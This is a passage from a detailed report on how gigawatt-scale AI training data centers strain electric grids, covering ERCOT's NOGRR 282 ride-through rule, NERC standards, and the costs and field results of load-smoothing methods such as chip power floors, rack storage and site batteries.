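If voltage dips cause the disconnections, one remedy is to support the voltage. Kang (2025), in *Status Updates*, tested this for West Texas and the Panhandle, using a model of the grid in 2030–31 with 11.3 GW of large electronic loads in the region. ERCOT assumed that each load would disconnect if voltage fell to 70% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and would not reconnect. In the worst case, the grid lost 6,452 MW of load. Fifteen of the events selected for detailed study caused losses of more than 2,600 MW each.

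Five additional synchronous condensers, spinning machines that support voltage without generating power, reduced the worst loss by 1 MW. ERCOT then added E-STATCOMs, fast electronic devices that support voltage and store some energy. With 152 of them, the worst loss was still 5,150 MW. With 387, placed at every 345-kilovolt connection point in the region, four events still caused losses above 2,600 MW, the largest being 2,997 MW. Kang calls these quantities "absurd".

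The devices can raise a sagging voltage, but they can't prevent a deep dip close to a short circuit. New lines strengthen the grid, but they also bring more places electrically closer to the short circuit. ERCOT got a far better result by changing one data center setting. When the equipment waited 70 milliseconds instead of 20 before disconnecting, the load loss fell to zero in every event listed.

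The case with 387 devices would just pass under the later threshold of 3,200 MW, but using that many devices would still be a poor solution when a 50-millisecond change in settings also solves the problem. The study may exaggerate the initial danger, because real data centers vary and many reconnect quickly, but that doesn't weaken the comparison between the two solutions.

A delay alone would not have prevented most of the 2024 loss in Virginia. Every dip was shorter than 70 milliseconds, but the counters would still have registered three of them. An effective rule has to cover repeated dips as well as the length of each dip.

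### The Texas ride-through rule

Texas regulators adopted such a rule on July 9, 2026. It is called NOGRR 282, short for Nodal Operating Guide Revision Request 282, and it took effect on August 1. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) contains the full text, including these minimum times for which a large computing site must stay connected:

| Voltage at the connection, as a share of normal | Minimum time |
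|---|---|
| Above 120% | None |
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | Indefinitely |
| 80% to just below 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to just below 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35% to just below 50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

All six dips in Virginia in 2024 would fall within these limits. The rule also bans a site from disconnecting solely because it has counted a certain number of dips, if it must ride through each of those dips individually. If equipment limitations make a counter necessary, the site must be able to stay connected through at least six voltage disturbances in 90 seconds, which would cover the six that occurred in 82 seconds on the Virginia line.

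When voltage dips to between 80% and 90% of normal, a site must keep drawing power but may cut its draw in proportion to the voltage. At 85%, for example, a site drawing 1,000 MW could drop to 850 MW. Deeper dips allow larger reductions. Once voltage returns above 90%, the site generally has two seconds to return to at least 90% of its earlier draw, or 900 MW in this example. A site that temporarily transfers its load to backup during a dip below 80% must start returning within a quarter of a second and reach 90% within half a second.

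Sites that complete their connection agreements and related requirements after January 1, 2028 face a stricter standard. When voltage is between 50% and 80%, they must keep drawing power from the grid or use the fast transfer. Cooling equipment gets more leeway than servers and may disconnect whenever voltage falls below 35%.

Until 2028, a separate transition rule for high voltage allows a site to disconnect if voltage stays above 108% of normal for five seconds or longer and its equipment needs protection. This gap is significant because high voltage triggered the second wave in Virginia in 2026.

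The rule also covers frequency. Sites must stay connected indefinitely between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz, and for 299 seconds from 57.5 to 58.8 Hz and from 61.2 to 63 Hz. This helps prevent one loss of load from setting off others.

### Exemptions and consequences

The rule exempts sites that were already running, or had ERCOT's approval to draw power, by November 14, 2025. A planned site can also qualify if its developer had signed the necessary agreements and committed the required money by that date, and if its studies were complete. Some sites that ERCOT's earlier study process did not cover can qualify under a narrow alternative if they start drawing power by the end of 2026.

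An exempt site loses its exemption if a later modification adds 75 MW or more to its peak demand. Developers often build AI campuses in stages, and those who plan to expand an older site should expect to bring it up to the new standard.

When a site fails to ride through a disturbance, its owner has 90 days from ERCOT's request to find the cause and report it. The owner then has 90 days to write a plan and 180 days to carry it out, unless ERCOT grants more time. The site could therefore stay on the grid for about a year with a known problem. But if ERCOT considers the risk imminent, it can order the site to disconnect until its owner shows that the site complies.

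### The objections

Data center companies raised technical problems with earlier drafts. The Data Center Coalition's *NOGRR Comments* (2026), filed in March, asked for several changes, and ERCOT accepted some of them.

| Subject | Coalition's request | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest frequency that sites must ride through | 57.5 Hz instead of 57.0 Hz | 57.5 Hz |
| Maximum current during a dip | 150% of normal maximum instead of 125% | 150%, for up to 0.5 seconds |
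| Time at 110–120% voltage | 0.5 seconds instead of 2 | 1 second |
| Time below 35% voltage | 0.02 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| Cutoff date for exemptions | June 30, 2026 | November 14, 2025 |

The disagreement over very low voltage mattered most for load loss. The coalition argued that dips below 35% are uncommon because they generally require a fault on all three phases of a line very near the site. But in Virginia in 2024, voltage fell to 25%, and the dips lasted two to three times as long as the coalition's limit. Under the coalition's proposal, some of the sites could have disconnected and still complied.

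Industrial customers and cryptocurrency miners challenged the rule's legal basis. Texas Industrial Energy Consumers and the Texas Blockchain Council argued that state law lists the kinds of companies that must follow ERCOT's rules, and that the list does not include retail customers. ERCOT replied that the law gives it a general duty to keep the grid reliable, and that it already regulates other companies not on the list. The industrial group wanted ERCOT to issue guidance and leave binding requirements to local utilities. ERCOT objected that the whole grid shares one frequency, so uncoordinated local standards would put everyone on it at risk.

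Several companies also called the rule retroactive, because it was approved in July 2026 with a cutoff date in November 2025. ERCOT answered that the rule would govern only future performance and that the exemptions protected projects already at a late stage. This is less reassuring for a developer who had ordered equipment by the cutoff but had not completed every step on ERCOT's list.

The Blockchain Council argued that dedicated batteries would be uneconomic and were unproven at the necessary scale, according to Utility Dive. Kang's result suggests some sites could achieve much of the benefit by changing their settings, but it doesn't show all existing equipment could safely wait longer. ERCOT still had a strong practical argument for acting, because since the start of 2023 it had recorded 28 events in which at least 100 MW of computing load disconnected because of voltage or frequency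 disturbances.

### NERC's alert and the national standards

National ride-through requirements are further off than those in Texas. NERC raised the issue with grid companies in *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), the Level 3 alert that also asked for data on ramp rates. NERC issued it on May 4, 2026, after responses to an earlier alert showed that companies generally lacked adequate procedures for computing loads.

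Grid companies had to acknowledge this alert by May 11 and report on their progress by August 3, but it "does not create a mandatory obligation" to take the seven actions it recommends. Companies face no penalties for declining, and the alert places no direct duty on data center owners.

The actions cover better models, stability studies, tests before a site opens, fast recorders and direct communication with the site's operators. NERC recommends testing a site at full load with voltage 10% above and below normal, where possible. It also wants planners to review a site again when its use changes, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.

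In one action, NERC asks grid companies to prevent ordinary faults from interrupting supply to computing loads. This action excludes cases where the customer's own equipment reduces the load, as happened in Virginia. For those cases, NERC asks companies to work with customers on ride-through "where possible" and within the capabilities of their equipment. The alert could therefore improve planning considerably and still not prevent another event like July's.

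On July 16, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC's standards, ordered NERC to file its first binding national standards for computing loads by December 31 (docket RD26-7). NERC was on track to meet that deadline in August, according to Wharton. NERC's standards project, 2026-02, is expected to require grid companies to set connection requirements and collect data for their models. The first phase will not set minimum ride-through times for voltage or frequency.

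NERC also plans to register the owners and operators of large computing sites, which would make them directly subject to its standards. The draft described in August covers sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above. In May, NERC was considering a threshold of 20 MW at 60 kilovolts.

Henry reports that FERC also wants a plan for further standards by March 31, 2027. A draft NERC paper recommends NOGRR 282 as the baseline, allowing local changes where studies support them. PJM expects ride-through requirements to become part of a NERC standard in 2027. Until then, a developer outside Texas may build equipment that meets today's local rules but needs changes soon after. Designing to the Texas standard now would reduce that risk.

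### Whether any rule caps one site

Neither ERCOT nor NERC has adopted a rule that caps the total size of a single site, but ERCOT came close in late 2024, when it proposed limiting the load at any one connection point. It proposed the limit because a single failure could disconnect all of a large site that had only one connection point. ERCOT's *PGRR Comments* (2024), filed that November on proposed changes to its planning guide, explain that the largest connection request ERCOT was tracking in 2022 was for 1 GW, but that two years later it regularly received requests for 2 to 4 GW.

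Oncor, a Texas transmission company, noted in its *PGRR Comments* (2024) that this limit overlapped with another ERCOT proposal on how much load a single failure could disconnect. ERCOT accepted a simpler approach with the same aim in its own *PGRR Comments* (2025). The resulting rule in ERCOT's *Planning Guide Section 9* (2025) limits the consequences of a failure but not the size of the site.

No single standard failure, such as the loss of a line, a transformer or two circuits on the same towers, may cut off more than 1,000 MW of load by removing the equipment that supplies it. This limit applies to projects that entered the study process on or after June 1, 2025, and to older ones that make a large enough modification. Data centers that switch to backup because of a voltage dip don't count toward the 1,000 MW, so ERCOT needs the separate 3,200 MW threshold.

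At its peak draw of 1.2 to 1.4 GW, the example site would break the rule if one line or transformer carried all its power. With enough independent lines and transformers, it could comply without losing any capacity. A 5 GW campus could in principle do the same, but it would need more equipment and suitable transmission lines nearby. The rule therefore affects how a developer connects a large site, and may make it more expensive or slower to build.

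Rules on power swings are also incomplete. ERCOT's 10 MW limit was still a proposal in June 2026, and ESIG's recommendations on ramp rates and cycling are not binding.

### How an operator can delay or curtail a site

A site can comply with every limit and still have to wait for ERCOT to study it. Since February 2026, every large load in Texas has had to pass a quarterly stability assessment before it first draws grid power. According to Cheng, the transmission company had to complete the preparations by May 1 for a site due to start in the last quarter of 2026, and by August 1 for one due to start in the first quarter of 2027.

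Under ERCOT's 2024 draft wording, a site that misses a deadline can't start in the corresponding quarter. Missing May 1 by a day could therefore delay the start by three months. At the current rate of growth, the single-site record rises by about 23% in that time. A developer can largely avoid this delay by supplying accurate models early, but changing equipment late may require a new stability study.

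Approval to start may also come with conditions. Each large site in Texas has a commissioning plan that sets how much power it may draw at each stage, and some stages may have to wait for new transmission equipment. If the quarterly assessment shows that a new site could push a potential loss above 3,200 MW, ERCOT will require an operating limit before it lets the site draw power. According to ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026), similar restrictions may apply to existing groups whose combined demand exceeds the threshold or is about to.

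ESIG reports that ERCOT has already had to leave more spare capacity on some transmission paths in case load suddenly disconnects. When load behind such a path drops out, the power it was using flows outward and can overload the path or make the grid unstable. ERCOT therefore lowers the permitted flow in advance, which restricts the generators behind the path even when no fault occurs.

A restriction on the data centers themselves could be severe. The largest group in Cheng's assessment could lose 5,957 MW at full approved capacity, so ERCOT would have to remove 2,757 MW of vulnerable load to reach the threshold. If ERCOT divided the cut among the group's sites in proportion to their size, a 1 GW site could run at only about 540 MW. The restriction would last until enough of the group could ride through a fault.

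## Smoothing the load at one site: results, costs and failures

To meet ERCOT's proposed limit of 10 MW, the 1 GW example site would have to remove about 97% of its 300 MW power swing. The two basic methods are to have the chips burn extra power during each pause, or to have batteries and capacitors charge during the pause and discharge when the chips start computing again.

Smoothing takes little stored energy. Suppose each step lasts four seconds. For 1.2 of those seconds the site draws 700 MW, which is 210 MW below its average, so perfect smoothing would mean storing 210 MW × 1.2 s = 252 megawatt-seconds, or 70 kilowatt-hours (kWh), about as much as an electric car's battery holds. The hard part is that the storage must absorb this energy at 210 MW, 21,600 times a day. Starts and crashes need more storage because the change in power lasts longer, but they are much rarer.

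### Filler computation

A developer can start with software, which needs no new equipment. A filler program gives each chip pointless arithmetic to do whenever its real work pauses. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) reports that data centers already use this technique, and critics object to the wasted electricity.

Choukse and colleagues built a filler program called Firefly. It reads each chip's activity about once a millisecond, and when activity falls below a set level, it runs matrix multiplications that can raise the chip's draw to its full rated power. Firefly needs these fast readings because countering a 20 Hz swing means adding work every 50 milliseconds, and a chip's reliable counters can take 100 milliseconds to report.

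Stopping the filler is harder than starting it. The counters don't distinguish filler from real work, so Firefly has to pause the filler at intervals to check whether training has resumed. These pauses, together with the memory and computing capacity Firefly takes up on the chip, slowed training by less than 5%. The monitoring also used a considerable number of ordinary processors. Because the filler and the training job share the chip so closely, a fault in the filler can crash the training job.

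Epoch AI estimates that Stargate Abilene, which is somewhat smaller than the example site, costs $32 billion. If the example site costs the same, a 5% slowdown is equivalent to losing $1.6 billion of the investment.

Google reduced the swing with a much smaller loss. *Balance of power* (Gan and Ranganathan, 2025) describes a change to the compiler, the software that turns a model into instructions for Google's TPU chips. The compiler finds the points where chips will synchronize, and the chip's main circuits then share the work more evenly around those points. In a test on realistic workloads, power fluctuations fell by nearly 50%, performance dropped by less than 1% and average power rose slightly. Temperature swings on the chip also halved, from about 20°C to 10°C, which should reduce wear.

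Lyu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing*, give Google's reduction as 47%, citing the same post, though the post's text gives only the rounder figure. With either figure, the example site would still swing by about 150 MW. Google also designs both its chips and its compiler, an advantage that most developers lack.

Filler programs can soften planned starts and stops by bringing chips up or down in groups, but they do not prevent load loss. They are less dependable in a crash, because whatever stops the training job may stop the filler too.

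### Ramp limits and power floors on the chip

NVIDIA has built a similar function into its GB200 chip. The operator sets how fast the chip's power may rise and fall, the minimum power it must draw during a job, and how long it holds that minimum after its work stops. The chip's own power controller enforces these settings. The controller reacts quickly and doesn't tie up other processors, and a cloud provider can turn the function on without changing the customer's training code.

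When a job fails, the delay makes the chips hold their power draw for a while, then lower it to idle at the chosen rate. This works only if the fault leaves the chips and their power supply running.

Choukse and colleagues tested the feature on real GB200 chips with an artificial square-wave load and a floor at 65% of rated power. They could only simulate its effect on actual training, using their production trace. With the floor at 90%, energy use rose by 10.5%. At the example site, which draws 910 MW on average, that would add about 96 MW, or $84 million a year at 10 cents per kWh. The site wouldn't need a larger grid connection, because filling in the dips doesn't raise the peak.

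The chips cannot remove the whole swing. Their power floor can be set no higher than 90% of rated power, and they may overshoot to 110% for up to about 50 milliseconds, which leaves a range of at least 20%. Chips account for 500 MW at the example site, so the remaining swing could reach 100 MW. If the racks' power supplies absorb the overshoots, as designers usually intend, the swing would be 50 MW, which is much less than 300 MW but still five times ERCOT's proposed limit.

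There is also some doubt about how long the feature will last. Its durability is limited, so the GB200 has a counter that tracks the feature's use. Choukse and colleagues expected a reasonable lifespan compared with the usual five years for a chip, but noted that only real training jobs would allow an accurate estimate.

NVIDIA's later GB300 system adds capacitors to the rack's power supply. According to Jensen and colleagues, the capacitors cover changes lasting up to about 60 milliseconds. The pauses in the example site's four-second steps last 1.2 seconds, so the system would still need to burn power or use a larger store of energy to cover them.

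### Storage in the rack

Storage wastes far less energy than filler, and it can lower the site's peak. Perfect smoothing would hold the example site at its average of 910 MW, so a developer could in principle run about 10% more computing on the same 1 GW connection.

Choukse and colleagues consider the rack the best place for storage. Racks already convert alternating current to the direct current that batteries use, a failed unit affects only one rack, and all the equipment between the rack and the grid carries a steadier load. Larger shared batteries have no advantage, because synchronous training makes the racks' power draw rise and fall together.

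Jensen and colleagues built such a device at Stanford, a 10-kilowatt prototype called EasyRider, and described it in April 2026. It sits between a rack and its power supply. Inductors and capacitors filter out the fastest variations, and a lithium iron phosphate battery handles the slower ones. Electronic circuits detect each change and trigger the battery directly. Designs that rely on software can take up to a second to register a change, and the pause may be over by then.

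In bench tests, the prototype smoothed both a scaled-down version of Choukse and colleagues' trace and the power patterns of two old NVIDIA chips training a small model. It kept the ramp rate below 10% of rated power per second and met the team's test limit for variations faster than 2 Hz. In the two-chip test, it used 19% less energy than a filler program, largely because the filler needed a warm-up period.

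These settings can be applied to the example site. A limit of 10% per second gives the battery a response time of about 10 seconds. For steps much shorter than that:

remaining swing ≈ swing × share of step at full power × share paused × step length ÷ response time

= 300 MW × 0.7 × 0.3 × 4 s ÷ 10 s ≈ 25 MW

With two-second steps, the remaining swing would be about 13 MW. The prototype's settings would remove more than 90% of the swing, but what remained would still exceed ERCOT's 10 MW limit. A response time of 30 seconds would reduce the remaining swing in the four-second case to about 8 MW. The battery would have to hold more energy, but the prototype uses less than 1% of its capacity.

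This spare capacity is also relevant to a disagreement about starts and crashes. Choukse and colleagues argue that the capacitors needed to cover them with rack storage would cost too much and fill too much of the rack. Jensen and colleagues use batteries, which hold far more energy than capacitors. If a crash cut the site's draw by 500 MW, batteries with a 10-second response would have to absorb about 5,000 megawatt-seconds across the whole site, or 1.4 megawatt-hours (MWh), which is well within their capacity.

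The prototype's parts cost $3,500, which is $0.35 per watt or $350 million per gigawatt. Jensen and colleagues calculate that this is less than 1.25% of the price of a GB200 rack. The figure excludes assembly and installation, but the battery was bigger than necessary and mass production should lower the price.

Battery life could change the cost considerably. The team's aging model predicts that the cells would keep at least 80% of their capacity for about 60 years on one H100 trace, and for about a decade on a trace with deeper and more frequent swings. No such pack has been used for years of training, so these predictions are unconfirmed.

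The other uncertainty is whether the design will scale, since a 1 GW site would need the equivalent of 100,000 prototypes. Engineers routinely connect power supplies in parallel, and if every rack stays within a ramp limit of 10% per second, the racks' combined load must too. However, any flaw in the design would appear in every rack at once.

### Batteries for the whole site

A site battery connects near the point where the data center meets the grid. An inverter converts between the battery's direct current and the grid's alternating current. How well the battery smooths the load depends heavily on how quickly it can respond to a change.

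In many battery plants, a central controller measures the site's power and sends commands to the inverters. *Mitigating Rapid AI Data Center Power Fluctuations with Grid-Forming Battery Storage* (Lyu, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites typical delays of about 450 milliseconds for plants that opened before 2015 and 100 milliseconds for recent ones. A grid-forming inverter avoids some of this delay. It maintains its own voltage and frequency, so when a change in load disturbs them, power flows into or out of the battery almost immediately.

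Lyu and colleagues' paper on communication delays repeats a claim that a grid-forming battery can offset only 40–60% of the fluctuations. The claim comes from *Solving AI Data Center Challenges with Agile Grid Forming BESS* (Dilley, 2025), a promotional article by the president of the inverter maker EPC Power. Dilley gives no data for the figure and contrasts it with the company's own product, which supposedly offsets nearly 100%.

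Pacific Northwest National Laboratory simulated a site with 400 MW of computing load, 40 MW of cooling and a 300 MW grid-forming battery. The battery cut the power swing by 54% on a strong grid and by about 77% on a weaker one. On a strong grid, the load barely disturbs the local voltage and frequency, so the inverter has little to react to and the grid supplies more of the swing. Dilley's figure is therefore plausible for strong grids but too pessimistic for weak ones, where smoothing matters most.

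With too much delay, the battery could cause instability. The better of the team's two control schemes worked well with delays of up to 100 milliseconds, but at 200 milliseconds the site's power began to oscillate.

In the paper on communication delays, the same team also measured the current flowing to the servers directly and had the battery try to cancel its fluctuations. This method removed the fluctuations completely when there was no delay, but failed with a delay of about 10 milliseconds, which a major American battery maker says it can achieve. Ten milliseconds is more than half a cycle of 60 Hz current, so the correction arrived out of step.

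The team fixed this by predicting the present current from the delayed signal. In simulation, the battery then reduced a 375 MW swing to 47 MW and the steepest ramp from 372 to 21 MW per second. That is an 87.5% reduction in the swing, compared with Dilley's 40–60%.

However, the battery increased the fastest variations, those between 30 and 60 Hz, nearly tenfold. They initially made up only about 0.02% of the fluctuation energy, but turbine shafts can resonate in this range, and ERCOT's proposed limit extends to 55 Hz. An engineer who checked only the size of the main swing would miss this problem.

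A supercapacitor, which responds quickly but stores little energy, could take over the faster variations. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (You, Lou and Yang, 2026) simulated a battery and supercapacitor together on a model of the northeastern American grid. Frequency swings at the worst-affected generator fell from 15.1 to 1.3 thousandths of a hertz. Even the larger figure is small compared with the half-hertz drop at which American grids start cutting off customers. These figures are a poor guide to stress on turbine shafts, which can be severe while the grid's frequency hardly moves.

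Site batteries have had at least some field testing. Lyu and colleagues cite a battery maker's May 2025 presentation to ERCOT, which reported that power variability fell 70% at one installation. That is the maker's own figure, but it is in line with the simulations.

A site battery can also help with load loss, which chip settings cannot. Dilley describes a battery that charges at the rate the data center was drawing before it disconnected, so that demand on the grid stays roughly the same until the servers return. NVIDIA also lists ride-through as a use for site batteries. A battery for this purpose has to be much larger. To replace the full 1 GW for half an hour, about as long as the data centers stayed off in Virginia in July 2026, it would need 1 GW of power and 500 MWh of empty capacity. Most sites would do better to change the settings that cause the disconnection.

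A 300 MW battery that can run for two hours holds 600 MWh. At an assumed installed price of $200 per kWh, it would cost $120 million. It would cost more than the $350 million estimated for rack storage only if the price exceeded about $580 per kWh. Dilley adds that a site battery can earn money by trading electricity or providing services to the grid, and that rack storage takes up valuable space in the data center.

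Jensen and colleagues argue for smoothing the load at the rack. They say a developer has to size a site battery for the expected peak from the start, and that the battery can fail as a single unit and leaves equipment inside the data center exposed to the swings. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* warns that rapid changes in load can harm this equipment, including transformers and backup power supplies. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since EPC Power sells inverters for site batteries and the Stanford team designed a rack device, but the point about internal equipment is hard to dispute.

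### Synchronous condensers

Developers sometimes consider synchronous condensers alongside batteries, but the two serve different purposes. Synchronous condensers, the spinning machines in ERCOT's West Texas study, support voltage and add inertia.

A condenser's rotor can release energy only by slowing down. Suppose a very large condenser holds 4,000 megawatt-seconds, as much as one of the 1,000 MW generators in Denholm and colleagues' example. If grid frequency fell by 0.06 Hz, or 0.1%, the rotor would release about 0.2% of its energy, or 8 megawatt-seconds. Smoothing one four-second step at the example site takes 252 megawatt-seconds. The condenser would therefore leave most of the power swing in place, though it could make the voltage at a weak connection less sensitive to it.

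ERCOT's simulations showed almost no benefit for load loss either. A cost per gigawatt of data center would not mean much, because the number of condensers needed depends on how weak the local grid is.

### The cost for one gigawatt

The table compares the remedies on a common basis, assuming a $32 billion site, electricity at 10 cents per kWh and site batteries at $200 per kWh.

| Remedy | Best test so far | Cost at a 1 GW site |
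|---|---|---|
| Filler program | Real chips | Up to 5% of computing, worth $1.6 billion, plus electricity |
| Google's compiler | Realistic workloads on TPUs | Under 1% of computing, worth $320 million, plus some electricity |
| Chip power floor at 90% | Simulation; real chips at a 65% floor | $84 million a year in electricity |
| Rack storage | 10-kilowatt prototype | $350 million in parts |
| 300 MW site battery | One installation, reported by its maker | $120 million |
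| Synchronous condensers | Regional grid simulation | Depends on the local grid |

As tested, none of these would bring the example site's swing under 10 MW alone, at least with four-second steps, but combinations could. If a 90% floor left a swing of 50 to 100 MW, rack storage with EasyRider's tested settings would reduce it to about 4 to 8 MW. A site battery that instead removed 87.5% of that swing would leave 6 to 13 MW, which is borderline.

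Choukse and colleagues recommend combining chip-level smoothing with rack storage, and adding site batteries for the largest deployments. They also recommend a monitoring system that detects dangerous frequencies and can slow the job or, as a last resort, disconnect equipment. With rack storage and a high power floor, the operator of the example site would pay about 1% of the construction cost upfront and up to $84 million a year. A slower battery response would allow a lower floor and a smaller electricity bill.

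These sums are too small to make a developer abandon a site, so timing is the greater concern. The chip features come with the chips. Site batteries can be ready in less than a year, according to FlexGen's *Powering data centers in the hyperscale era*, but FlexGen sells them and its estimate probably assumes a smooth project. A developer who orders a battery early could install it during construction, but might face months of restricted operation if the problem is discovered only after opening. EasyRider is still a research prototype, so a developer planning a site around rack storage on that scale has to allow time for it to become a product.

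### Cracked turbines and worn-out batteries

Smoothing has gone badly at some sites. For the August 2026 article, Bloomberg reporter Malik drew on interviews with more than three dozen power experts in the United States and Europe. Almost all of them said the physical stress on data centers was evident. Batteries, generators and cooling systems were failing or wearing out early.

Several people told Malik about broken cranks on small gas engines. One said that gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had cracked, and that batteries there now help smooth the load and reduce the strain on them. Malik has only this one unnamed source for the Memphis cracks, and SpaceX, xAI's parent company, did not respond to Malik's questions. The head of GeoPura, which supplies hydrogen for fuel cells used in smoothing, said turbines have also cracked at much smaller data centers in Britain.

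The Uptime Institute and others told Malik that operators had sometimes replaced smoothing batteries within months or even weeks. But Jensen and colleagues predicted that such batteries would last at least a decade.

The type and size of battery may explain the difference. EasyRider's battery is so large for its task that each cycle barely changes its charge. Ordinary backup batteries in a data center hold only a few minutes of energy, and Lyu and colleagues point out that these batteries were not designed for continual smoothing. Google found that large power swings can trigger backup power systems unnecessarily and shorten their lives. The batteries that failed were installed for smoothing, but Malik's article doesn't give their type or size.

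A person who finances data centers told Malik that some were running only about 80% of the time, although investors had expected nearly continuous operation. At a $32 billion site, 20% downtime would leave the equivalent of $6.4 billion idle. The article doesn't show how much of this downtime came from power swings. But if $350 million of rack storage raised uptime by just over one percentage point, it would put an equal amount of idle investment back to use.

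Some of the reported swings are larger than the 300 MW assumed for the example site. The head of Mainspring Energy said that half the load of a gigawatt data center can flicker on and off every few seconds. The founder of Heron Power Electronics said that a 1 GW facility may draw 1.5 GW for a split second. That 50% overshoot is well above the 10% chip-level overshoot that Choukse and colleagues describe as the minimum setting. Both executives' companies could profit from the problem, and neither figure comes with a published measurement. A developer should still measure short peaks directly.

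Similar conflicts of interest affect the evidence on turbine shafts. Investor's Business Daily's *AI data center turbines, backlogged for years, are suffering early deaths* quotes Chaudhuri, a Pennsylvania State University researcher who studied how fluctuating loads twist these shafts. Tesla, which sells large batteries for smoothing, helped fund the study. Chaudhuri had heard of shafts snapping, including one on a generator of at least 50 MW. The mechanism is well understood, but secondhand reports can't show how often shafts break.

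### Why on-site generation is harder

Much of this damage was to generators at the data centers themselves. According to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026), 59 data centers with a combined capacity of about 90 GW plan to build their own power supply, in many cases to avoid waiting years for a grid connection. However, power is harder to keep stable at sites that run without the grid.

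A large grid spreads each swing over hundreds of generators. If six 200 MW gas turbines supplied the example site instead, with the same inertia for their size as the generators in Denholm and colleagues' example, they would together hold 4,800 megawatt-seconds of rotational energy. If their output stayed at the site's average, the load would add and remove 252 megawatt-seconds in every four-second step, and frequency would move up and down by about 1.6 Hz. On Denholm and colleagues' 30,000 MW grid, it would move by about 0.06 Hz.

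The turbines can't follow the load fast enough to solve this. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) gives a ramp rate of about 0.5 MW per second for a top-quality 200 MW gas turbine used for balancing. Six of these turbines would ramp at 3 MW per second and need 100 seconds to follow a 300 MW drop, but the chips would be back at full power after 1.2 seconds.

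A crash that suddenly cut the site's load by 500 MW would be worse, because the six turbines would take almost three minutes to reduce their output by that much. A battery would have to absorb 500 MW at first and about 12 MWh in all. EasyRider's tested settings would not be enough, because they let the load change by 10% per second. At a 1 GW site that is 100 MW per second, more than thirty times what the turbines can follow. The chips could help by reducing their power draw slowly, if they still worked after the crash.

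Developers of some planned sites have chosen very large batteries for this reason. Energy-Storage.news' *Is AI’s power problem becoming the US energy storage market’s golden opportunity?* describes projects with batteries of 500 to 600 MW that can run for two hours. The gas turbines will run at constant output while the batteries follow the data center's load. At $200 per kWh, such a battery would cost $200 million to $240 million. That is much more than the 300 MW example but less than 1% of the cost of a $32 billion site.

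The generators' shafts are also close to the source of the disturbance, with no distant machines to share the force. When one breaks, a site without a grid connection may have nothing to replace it. New turbines take years to arrive, so premature wear could reduce a site's capacity long after the operator has fixed the power swings.

A company that owns its generators has the advantage of being able to coordinate the training job, the batteries and the turbines, and an isolated site can't spread its oscillations to the public grid. Damage at these sites is therefore good evidence of what unsmoothed training does to machinery, though not of how large a site a grid can accommodate.

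### Missing equipment or a technical limit

Several of Malik's sources blamed haste, saying that developers wanted computing capacity quickly and did not install enough batteries, capacitors and other smoothing equipment. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey (2025) write in *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* that the problem surprised the leading AI companies, although Meta had already mentioned it in its paper on Llama 3, which was trained on a cluster of only about 30 MW.

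The broken cranks and cracked turbines fit this explanation, since they suggest that operators exposed ordinary generators to a load their designers had not expected. The remedies use familiar components and probably cost little compared with the computing they protect. At Memphis, xAI responded to the damage by adding batteries. The company also operates Colossus 2, the second-largest site in Epoch AI's ranking, so the damage has evidently not stopped it from building near the current maximum size.

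The early battery failures are the best evidence that the problem is not simply neglect, since those operators had installed smoothing equipment and it did not last. Buying more of the same equipment might only increase replacement costs. They need batteries with enough capacity to keep each cycle shallow, controls fast enough to act in time, and protection close enough to the racks to cover the equipment inside.

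Designing all this can delay a site. Joulent, which is developing a 2.67 GW campus in West Texas with Chevron, told Malik that power delivery will start in 2028 instead of 2027 because of extra engineering time. The extra work is meant to reach the 99.999% reliability that Microsoft requires, or about five minutes of downtime a year. That target is at least partly the customer's choice. A training run can restart from a checkpoint after an interruption, so a customer might accept lower reliability at a site used only for training, which could then open sooner.

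No published account describes a site that installed well-matched storage and chip controls and still had its generators fail or its swing stay above the permitted level. Such a result would make the case for a technical limit much stronger. There is also no published account of a gigawatt site that has met a 10 MW limit for months of training. The detailed results published so far come from a 10 kW prototype and from simulations of a 300 MW battery. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, near Denver, now has a test site with its own chips and generators where developers can try out their equipment together.

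## Splitting a run over long-distance fiber without changing the algorithm

A developer can split a training run across several sites joined by optical fiber instead of smoothing one large load. The simplest way to do this keeps the ordinary synchronous algorithm, so the sites have to combine their gradients at every step. The main drawback is the time chips spend waiting for data to travel between sites.

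### Dividing the batch

The chips inside a single site already divide each batch among themselves, a method called data parallelism. Multi-site training extends this method over longer distances. Every site holds a full copy of the model and processes a share of each batch proportional to its computing power. The sites then average their gradients, giving more weight to those that processed more data. Apart from rounding errors, the result is the same as if one site had processed the whole batch.

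Large models don't fit on one chip, so developers also have to split up the model. Tensor parallelism divides the calculations within each layer, and the chips must exchange partial results before starting the next layer. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 61 layers. If its chips were 1,000 km apart, one exchange of about 10 milliseconds per layer would add 0.6 seconds to every forward pass. NVIDIA therefore advises developers to keep tensor parallelism inside a site.

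Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a different set of layers. It tolerates distance better because only the results at the boundary between two groups have to travel. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* keeps it inside each site, while NVIDIA considers it suitable for long distances too. *CrossPipe* (2025) argues that it is the most feasible method between data centers, and *GeoPipe* (2025) describes a pipeline system tested on 64 Huawei chips in three data centers.

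Whether data parallelism or a pipeline is better depends partly on batch size. Data parallelism sends one number for each of the model's weights, however large the batch is. A pipeline sends thousands of numbers for each token (a word fragment that the model reads). The larger DeepSeek model has 1.6 trillion weights and represents each token with at least 7,168 numbers, so a pipeline would send less data only for batches below about 220 million tokens. A basic pipeline also stops if any site fails, because no other site has that site's layers.

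### Epoch AI's 10 GW network

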